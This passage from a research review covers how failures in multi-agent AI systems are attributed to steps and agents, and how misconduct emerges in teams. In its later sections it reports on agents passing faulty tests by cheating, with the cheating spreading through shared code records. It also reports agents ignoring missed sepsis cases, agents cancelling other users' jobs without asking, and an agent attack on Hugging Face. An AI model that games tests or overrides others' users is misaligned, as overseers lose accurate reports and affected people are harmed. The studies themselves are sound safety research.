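One rule, which Who&When uses, blames the earliest error whose correction would have rescued the run. In simplified form, the decisive step is

i* = min { i : correcting step i makes the run succeed }

Replacing 1891 with 1887 at step 2 would have produced a correct list, so this rule blames the subagent.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable:

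t* = min { t : every possible continuation after step t fails }

After step 2 the run could still have succeeded, because the verifier was supposed to catch errors like this one. It could no longer succeed after step 4, so the verifier is at fault under this rule. Chen and colleagues give a nearly identical example, in which a verifier misses an invented fact two steps after it appears.

Taken literally, the second rule would select a step after the verifier's. The orchestrator could still have looked up the date itself at step 5, so failure was not inevitable until the list went out. Chen and colleagues avoid this result by also asking whose job it was to catch the error, so their answer depends on what each agent was supposed to do as well as on what could still have happened.

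Which rule is more useful depends on the repair. A developer who wants subagents to stop inventing dates should look at step 2, and one who wants the system to still succeed when one does should look at step 4. But the same answer can be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Some runs contain several errors, and correcting only one would not prevent the failure. For these, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure most.

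### TraceElephant's 220 failed runs

Who&When's logs show what each agent wrote but omit most of what it read. Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of the cases, a developer could not reliably identify the cause of the failure from these logs. For TraceElephant, published in April 2026, they ran three existing systems on research questions and software repairs and kept the 220 of 380 runs that failed. A small program between each system and its language model copied every request and reply, so the traces contain full inputs as well as outputs. They also include the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's code.

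The best method that only read the traces was a GPT-4o agent that could look up any step. When it also had the correct answer or the test results for the task, it named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without them, it scored 59.1% and 26.1%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model would probably do better.

Chen and colleagues then hid parts of the traces:

| What the method could see | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
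|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66 | 30 |
| No metadata | 57 | 23 |
| No inputs | 56 | 19 |
| Neither | 54 | 17 |

Their headline result is that full traces improve step accuracy by 76%, a relative increase from 17% to 30% that comes from restoring both the inputs and the metadata. Hiding only the inputs lowers step accuracy by 11 points, or over a third. In the museum example, an investigator without the inputs would see that the verifier approved the list, but not whether anyone had asked it to check the dates.

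Planning mistakes can be especially hard to find. Orchestrators and planners caused between 18% and 29% of the failures, depending on the system. Their mistakes, such as a bad split of the task, may not show until much later in the run. When runs from one of the systems, Magentic-One, are divided into thirds by how early the decisive step came, the method found the right step in only 8% of runs in the earliest third, compared with 52% in the latest.

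A second method could also re-run the system. It picked up to three suspected steps, changed the input to each so that the agent would avoid the suspected error, and checked the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs, and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. The gain may be small because the re-runs tested only whether the agents behaved better for three steps, not whether the run would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues stopped there because many failures came from faults in a system's design that one correction might not fix.

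The three human annotators, all experienced in building such systems, didn't always agree. In the first round, before they discussed uncertain cases, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is unclear how many traces had more than one annotator in that round. They then discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed, so the final labels look more certain than the first judgements were.

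### Fixed teams and teams assembled on the fly

TraceElephant allows an indirect test of the claim that learned orchestration makes failures harder to attribute. In Captain-Agent, a controlling agent assembles a new team for each task, while in Magentic-One an orchestrator directs the same specialists every time. SWE-Agent is a single agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate components.

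| System | Failed runs | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent | 85 | 67.1 | 30.6 |
| Magentic-One | 91 | 67.0 | 30.8 |
| SWE-Agent | 44 | 63.6 | 29.6 |

Accuracy in tracing failures was almost identical for Captain-Agent, which creates roles during a run, and Magentic-One. Both systems worked on questions from the same two benchmarks, so the result suggests that creating roles during a run does not make failures harder to trace.

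This is weak evidence against the claim. With so few runs, the comparison could easily miss a true difference of ten points. Captain-Agent's runs were also shorter, averaging 20.5 model calls compared with 29.3. That probably made the decisive step easier to find, which could have hidden any difficulty caused by unfamiliar roles.

A bigger problem is that Magentic-One has a fixed team, but a model still decides during the run which specialist to use and what to tell it. ChatDev's programmers, by contrast, had set the order of work in advance. The comparison therefore shows only that a fixed list of agents made little difference. Nobody had trained either orchestrator to delegate, so the comparison can't show what training adds.

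Results on Who&When also suggest that other differences matter more than whether the roles are fixed. Its runs come from the same two systems, and Liao and colleagues' method found the right step in 50.0% of the Captain-Agent runs but only 32.8% of the Magentic-One runs. The Captain-Agent runs in that benchmark are about a third as long as the Magentic-One runs.

### Better methods and easy shortcuts

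Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, starts from the visible failure, such as a wrong date in the list, and works backwards through the steps that supplied information to it. A language model then goes through those steps in order and marks where an error enters, spreads or gets corrected. EMFA separately looks for loops in which agents repeat work without progress. These searches produce up to four possible causes, and the model judges from the trace, without re-running anything, which one would have made the run succeed if corrected.

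| Who&When runs | Measure | Asking a model directly (%) | EMFA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One (58) | Agent | 48.3 | 74.1 |
| | Step | 5.2 | 32.8 |
| Captain-Agent (126) | Agent | 59.5 | 66.7 |
| | Step | 15.9 | 50.0 |

EMFA does much better than giving a model the whole log, but only slightly better than the best earlier method. On the Magentic-One runs, it leads that method by 3.45 points in step accuracy, a difference of two runs. DCFA, which also maps how steps depend on each other, improved step accuracy on the same benchmark by up to 8.27% over earlier methods.

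Another approach is to train a small model on labelled failures. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trained one with fewer than 10 million parameters. On test runs from the same collection as its training data, it found the right agent in 81.0% of runs and the right step in 63.3%. On Who&When, without further training, it found the right agent in 45.7% and the right step in 20.1%. Its guesses still helped DeepSeek V4 Pro, which found the right step in 22.3% of the Who&When runs on its own and 43.5% when given the guesses as hints.

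A method can also score well without identifying what caused a failure. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents that mostly failed by giving up. On three of their test sets, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, because by convention the label marks where the agent gave up. When they replayed 596 failed runs, they found an action that made success impossible in only 66 of them (11.1%). A step's position predicts the label less well on Who&When, where the best position-based rule is right 12% of the time on one set and 16% on the other, so position can't explain EMFA's results.

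A swarm can also fail by giving up. If an orchestrator stops after 180 of the 200 museums, no earlier step made the full list impossible. An investigator can name the decision to stop as the cause, but the real cause may be the slow progress before it.

Artificial failures can contain other clues. *Who&When Pro* (2026) has 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error, so the faulty step is known exactly. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that for one of the systems in this dataset, the agent's recorded reasoning stops at the injected error. Picking the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1. Models trained on these labels scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. Models without that training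 lost at most 9 points. ASCon's drop on unfamiliar runs could have a similar cause, though the systems and the labelling also differed.

### When experts blame different steps

All these scores assume that each failure has one right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) drops that assumption in its benchmark, MP-Bench. Three experts independently read 289 runs, marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

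Experts disagree partly because they have different ideas of how the task should have gone. In one example, an expert who expects the agents to start by searching the web blames the decision to write code, while another considers code a reasonable start and blames a later step.

In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them, and score a method by how similar its ranking is. The score runs from 0 to 1 and counts the top five steps, giving more weight to those that several experts marked. Claude Sonnet 4.5, sampled three times, scored 0.44 on Magentic-One runs and 0.79 on Captain-Agent runs, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combining three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82.

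They overstate their case when they conclude that models seemed bad at attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. A ranking score gives partial credit, so it can't be compared with the share of exact matches. Their experts also had a different task from TraceElephant's annotators, and two people can mark different sets of faulty steps and still agree on which one was decisive. Even so, a short ranked list with reasons would probably be more useful to a developer than a single step that is wrong two times in three.

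### Blaming an orchestrator that wrote the roles

In a fixed-role framework, developers can use agent-level attribution to decide what to change. If ChatDev's reviewer causes a third of its failures, a developer can rewrite the reviewer's prompt and count the failures again. A trained orchestrator may call a subagent "museum researcher" in one run and "archive specialist" in the next, or use the same name for two different jobs. The developer then can't easily count failures by role and would have to group subagents by their briefs instead. When every subagent runs on the same policy, the faulty one is also just a context that no longer exists, so any lasting repair has to change the policy, the harness or the instructions that all the agents share.

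The orchestrator also writes the briefs that determine what each subagent is supposed to do. Suppose at step 3 it had told the verifier only to check that every row contained a year. The verifier would have followed its brief by approving 1891, so it would no longer be to blame. Under TraceElephant's rule, the last missed chance would be the orchestrator's, because no other agent had the job of checking the dates. Under Who&When's rule, the subagent that invented the date would still be to blame.

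Suppose the first brief had also said to leave no blanks. The subagent still shouldn't have invented a date, but the orchestrator had left it no honest way to finish. An investigator who judges the work by the briefs will tend to blame subagents for the orchestrator's mistakes. The investigator should instead judge all the work, including each brief, by the user's request.

Even if the investigation finds that the brief was at fault, the developer can't look up why the orchestrator wrote "leave no blanks", because a trained orchestrator's habits are in its weights, not in code. It may have learned the phrase because complete tables earned higher rewards in training, or written it by chance this once.

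To check whether the orchestrator habitually writes a brief like the one in a failed run, a developer can return it to the same point fifty times and count how often it writes a similar one. If it does so forty times, the brief reflects a habit. The developer can then add a rule against it to the prompt or train the model further, though further training may change other habits as well. Counting briefs doesn't show whether a different brief would have prevented the failure. To find that out, the developer has to continue the run with a different brief, just as finding the value of an untried alternative in training requires trying it.

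These difficulties follow from how trained orchestrators work, but nobody seems to have measured how much they reduce investigators' accuracy in finding the cause of a failure. A direct test would run one model on the same tasks with the same harness, before and after it learned to delegate, and compare how often investigators found the cause of its failures.

### What a trace must record

The difference between 19% and 30% step accuracy in TraceElephant shows that the inputs need to be in the trace. For a swarm, an investigator would need at least the following:

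| What to record | What it could settle about the museum list |
|---|---|
| The user's full request and any standing instructions | Whether the user said what "founded" means |
| Which agent started each subagent, and the full brief | Whether anyone asked the verifier to check the dates |
| Everything in an agent's context at each step | Whether the orchestrator had already seen 1887 |
| Each tool call with its raw result | Whether the page the subagent read gave a date |
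| Each report before and after any shortening | Whether the subagent called 1891 a guess and the summary left that out |
| Start and finish times | Whether a warning arrived before the orchestrator sent the next brief |
| Step and token limits, and how much was left | Whether the verifier finished or ran out of steps |
| Model version and sampling settings | Whether a re-run uses the same policy |

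TraceElephant already records most of the inputs, outputs and tool results, but it assumes that one agent acts at a time, so it can number the steps. In a swarm with a hundred subagents working at once, the order of lines in a log doesn't show what information each agent had, so the trace also has to record which agent started which and when each message arrived. Traces this complete may contain private instructions or a company's internal methods. A customer who uses somebody else's hosted system may see only the outputs.

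Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that an investigator who only reads the trace of a finished run, even a complete one, can't distinguish what caused the failure from what merely happened alongside it. To support a claim that the verifier's brief caused the failure, the investigator would have to restore the system to the moment before step 4, change only the brief, and let the run continue.

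Restoring that moment exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. The copies restored from each state all behaved alike, so comparing them with one another didn't reveal that some differed from the original run. They differed from it in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

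The saved states left out the program's position in its stream of random numbers, so different tool calls failed after the restart. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, every restored run matched the original. None of these differences changed the final result in their test, and the researchers didn't measure the effect on agents that run on a language model. Still, an investigator who changes a brief and sees a different outcome needs to know that the brief caused it, rather than a tool that happened to work the second time.

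An exact repeat may be impossible with a model on another company's servers, because the same input can produce different text. The investigator then has to run the task several times with the original brief and several times with the changed one, and compare how often each succeeds. For a swarm that starts dozens of subagents per attempt, this could cost many times as much as the run that failed.

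## Misconduct that arises between agents

Failure attribution is the search for an agent that did something wrong. In some failures, every agent does its part acceptably and the harm comes from a task that no agent took on. In others, an agent breaks a rule because it saw a teammate break it. Testing the model without other agents would miss both kinds of failure.

### Nine agents and a sepsis program

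In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams running on the same model to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents were told the program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

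No program could meet both the budget and the goal for catching sepsis cases. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 have sepsis. A budget of $1,000 per patient pays for 14 treatments, so even a perfect program would miss half the cases. Catching 27 of the 28 would cost $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose which goal to give up, and Srinivasan and colleagues compared their choices.

In each team, a project manager split the program into eight modules, and eight coders wrote one module each and couldn't message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five Claude models tested, the teams' programs missed about 16 more of the 28 patients than the single agents' programs did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models.

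A second task involved a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models lost 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a model will behave in a team by testing it alone, or even by testing it in a team on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who were slower to help when others were present. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the traces and record whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, whether any saw it miss patients, and whether any tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three steps were rarer in teams, even though any of a team's nine agents could have taken them. Some agents that saw the problem said another agent should fix it, argued that it didn't need fixing,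 or handed in their module without comment.

Averaged over the five models, single agents' programs caught 24.1 points more cases than the teams' programs. Controlling for testing, discovering and fixing reduced the difference to only 3.9 points. This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility on the sepsis task, but not proof, because the experimenters assigned the teams but not the behaviours. Sonnet also had access to each run's outcome when it labelled the trace, which may have influenced the labels. On the recommender task, the same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant.

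Keeping to an assigned module is not misconduct in itself. Developers train agents to follow instructions, and an agent that rewrites other agents' code without permission can also do damage. The problem on the sepsis task was that no coder's brief covered the whole program. An orchestrator that has learned to write such a brief could prevent this by adding one.

### Putting one agent in charge of safety

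Several plausible remedies did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues had coders review each other's work, assigned separate reviewers, and had the manager review everything, with and without instructions to look for safety problems. They also told each of the eight coders that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety.

Making one agent responsible worked better. The manager named one coder as safety lead and allowed it to change any file. In another version, the manager wrote a document of safety requirements before splitting the work. The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

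| Change | Sepsis | Share of the sepsis gain linked to testing, discovering and fixing | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
| Safety document and lead | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |

The lead seems to work by making sure somebody tests the finished program. The document barely changed how often teams did that, so it probably made each coder more cautious within its own module. On the recommender task, the lead alone added very little, so the sepsis result may not generalise far.

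A higher safety score is also not always better. A program that treats everyone catches every case but costs $4,000 per patient, and 31% of the sepsis runs had a perfect safety score. When a team with a lead and a document outscores a single agent, it has moved further towards safety and away from saving money, which a hospital may or may not want.

The remedies were also effective in at least one other kind of work. Srinivasan and colleagues had agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom made unethical requests, such as help evading sanctions. Claude Opus 4.1 teams scored lower on ethics than a single agent, but they scored higher than the single agent when an ethics lead had authority over the team. Most of the newer models had a smaller gap between teams and single agents on this task.

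### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions explicitly forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated.

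Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about four fifths of them on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, usually labelled as accepted or rejected. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. They did so because of one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

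An orchestrator could easily cause the same problem by writing "finished when all tests pass" in a brief. If one of the tests is wrong, a subagent may take that line as permission to cheat.

Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of this difference could come from problems that made cheating especially tempting, so Vaid also planted cheats in the record. A single planted cheat, labelled as accepted, raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

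Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models or other settings. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), which Vaid cites, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Catching a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw one in the record cheated anyway. Code labelled as rejected still shows how to pass the faulty test. It may be safer to remove the code than to label it, though Vaid did not test this.

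Warnings worked well if they came early. When an unlabelled record showed one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the record had labelled a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after cheating first appeared, its overall rate had risen from 11% to 30%. In networks where honest agents posted warnings, it had risen to only 12%. These results came from one programming problem. On a second, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

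Separate contexts seem to limit the spread of cheating. When agents went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A subagent that receives only a brief also starts with a fresh context, so a cheat would have to reach it through the orchestrator. Avalon-M1 removes this separation by letting agents read each other's traces.

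### What training might change

*Worse Together* also tested its budget-sharing assistants without a lead. Each assistant works for a different person. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did.

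Runs with this interference usually scored higher overall than runs of the same scenario without it. Training such a team only on its total score could therefore teach the agents to override each other's users.

None of these three studies trained a model to orchestrate. The experimenters set the number of agents, their roles and whose work they could see, and kept the models' weights fixed. The results show what can happen when people put existing models into teams. The effect of training a model to direct its own team has not yet been measured.

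Training could reduce these problems or make them worse. If missed sepsis cases lowered the reward, an orchestrator should learn to have an agent test the whole program, much as Avalon-M1's agents learned to review each other's work more often. But if the reward came from a faulty test, shared credit would reinforce the cheat and any message that passed it on. A fairly direct experiment would run one model on Srinivasan and colleagues' tasks before and after it learned to delegate, letting it choose its own team both times.

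### Who can answer for a group

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns a real case in which investigators had to look for responsibility in a group of agents. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

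People can place responsibility for what a group of agents does at five levels. The table applies them to an imaginary hospital that uses a sepsis program written by a team of agents.

| Level | Who or what might be responsible | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Step | The choice of a cut-off that sends too many patients home | The cut-off, followed by a new run |
| Agent | The coder that saw the missed cases and handed in its module anyway | Its brief or its permissions |
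| Policy | The model that every agent ran on | Its weights, through more training |
| Developer | The company that trained the model | How it trains and tests models in teams |
| Deployer | The hospital that set an impossible budget and used the program | Its goals, its checks and its choice of system |

Identifying the step, agent or policy involved can help explain the harm, but only the developer and the deployer can compensate a patient's family or answer to a court. The developer and deployer may be the same company. A 2025 bill text from the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, including its developer. OpenAI would apparently be both developer and deployer in its Navier–Stokes run.

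Srinivasan and colleagues' results suggest that whoever organises the team shares the responsibility. With the same model weights, the number of missed patients depended heavily on whether one agent was assigned to check the whole program. A trained orchestrator decides whether to assign that job, so some of the responsibility moves from whoever would have designed the team to the company that trained the orchestrator.

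Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that an agent that delegates work should also assign authority and responsibility, as people do in organisations. Otherwise, responsibility is spread across agents and it's hard to tell who is to blame. The paper borrows the idea of a zone of indifference, the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without considering whether they are right. For a current model, this is roughly every request that doesn't trigger a safety refusal. In a long chain of delegation, a request can become slightly more harmful at each link without any agent seeing a reason to stop. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a person to confirm them, and they want stricter liability rules for actions that can't be undone.

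The safety lead is a small test of pairing responsibility with authority, and it worked on the sepsis task. The same task shows a weakness in another recommendation, which is to keep splitting a task until an agent can verify the result of each part. All eight modules could pass their own tests while the assembled program sent dying patients home, so someone also has to verify the whole program.

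### One policy in every role

Using one policy in every role might make it easier to identify the developer responsible for a harm but harder to find the step that caused it. A single developer trained the planner, workers and reviewers in an Avalon-M1 team. The Conductor's team may combine work from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models under a planner trained by someone else, so each company can blame the others if the team causes harm.

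Identifying the developer is rarely the main difficulty, because a harness can log which model it called at every step, even when a team mixes models from different developers. Responsibility is harder to assign when a model has open weights, because other companies can retrain it, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5. Even when a single developer made every model, it can still be unclear how much of the blame belongs to the deployer.

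Copies of one model tend to share blind spots, so a worker and its reviewer can both be at fault, which may make the decisive step harder to find. When responsibility is spread across agents, there may be no wrong step at all. If nobody ran the finished sepsis program, the decisive event is the missing test, and an investigator could blame the manager for not assigning it or any of the eight coders for not volunteering to do it.

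A team of different models could neglect the same test, though, so this difficulty comes from how the work was split. Sharing a single policy even makes a run easier to replay, because one model version is easier to preserve than five. The decisive step is probably harder to find in large teams that organise themselves, but sharing a policy is only a small part of the reason.

### Liability without a decisive step

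The law could hold developers liable without requiring anyone to identify the step where the misconduct arose. In December 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If enacted, most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

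This clause suits a swarm running on one policy, because every agent is the same developer's model and a court wouldn't need to decide which of them acted. In a mixed team, the court might first have to work out whose model acted. The clause also covers only some of the harm a team can do. If a hospital is the customer, its patients are third parties, but a user who receives a museum list with a wrong date is not. The developer of the sepsis team might also argue that the harm didn't count as unintended, since the hospital had asked for a program that would send most patients home.

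Other proposals would require victims to prove even less about the cause of the harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, has drafted a model law for US states that makes developers liable for catastrophic harms. A victim would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. Neither a patient's family nor the court would have to establish which of nine agents should have tested the program. However, a single hospital's missed cases might not count as a catastrophe.

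If only the developer had to pay, the deployer would have less reason to be careful. A hospital, for example, would have less reason to insist on a safety lead or to set a budget that its doctors can accept. If only the deployer had to pay, developers would have less reason to test their models in teams. A second model law from the Future of Life Institute would let a victim claim from the developer, the distributor or the deployer, and would base each one's share on its actual contribution to the harm.

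Sharing the cost this way again raises the question of what caused the harm, but a court could answer it without identifying one step as the cause. It could ask experts to rerun the team many times on a realistic budget, with and without a safety lead. If a safety lead prevents most of the missed cases, whoever set up the team without one contributed to the harm. That is the person who wrote the roles in a fixed-role framework, but it may be the developer if the orchestrator was trained.
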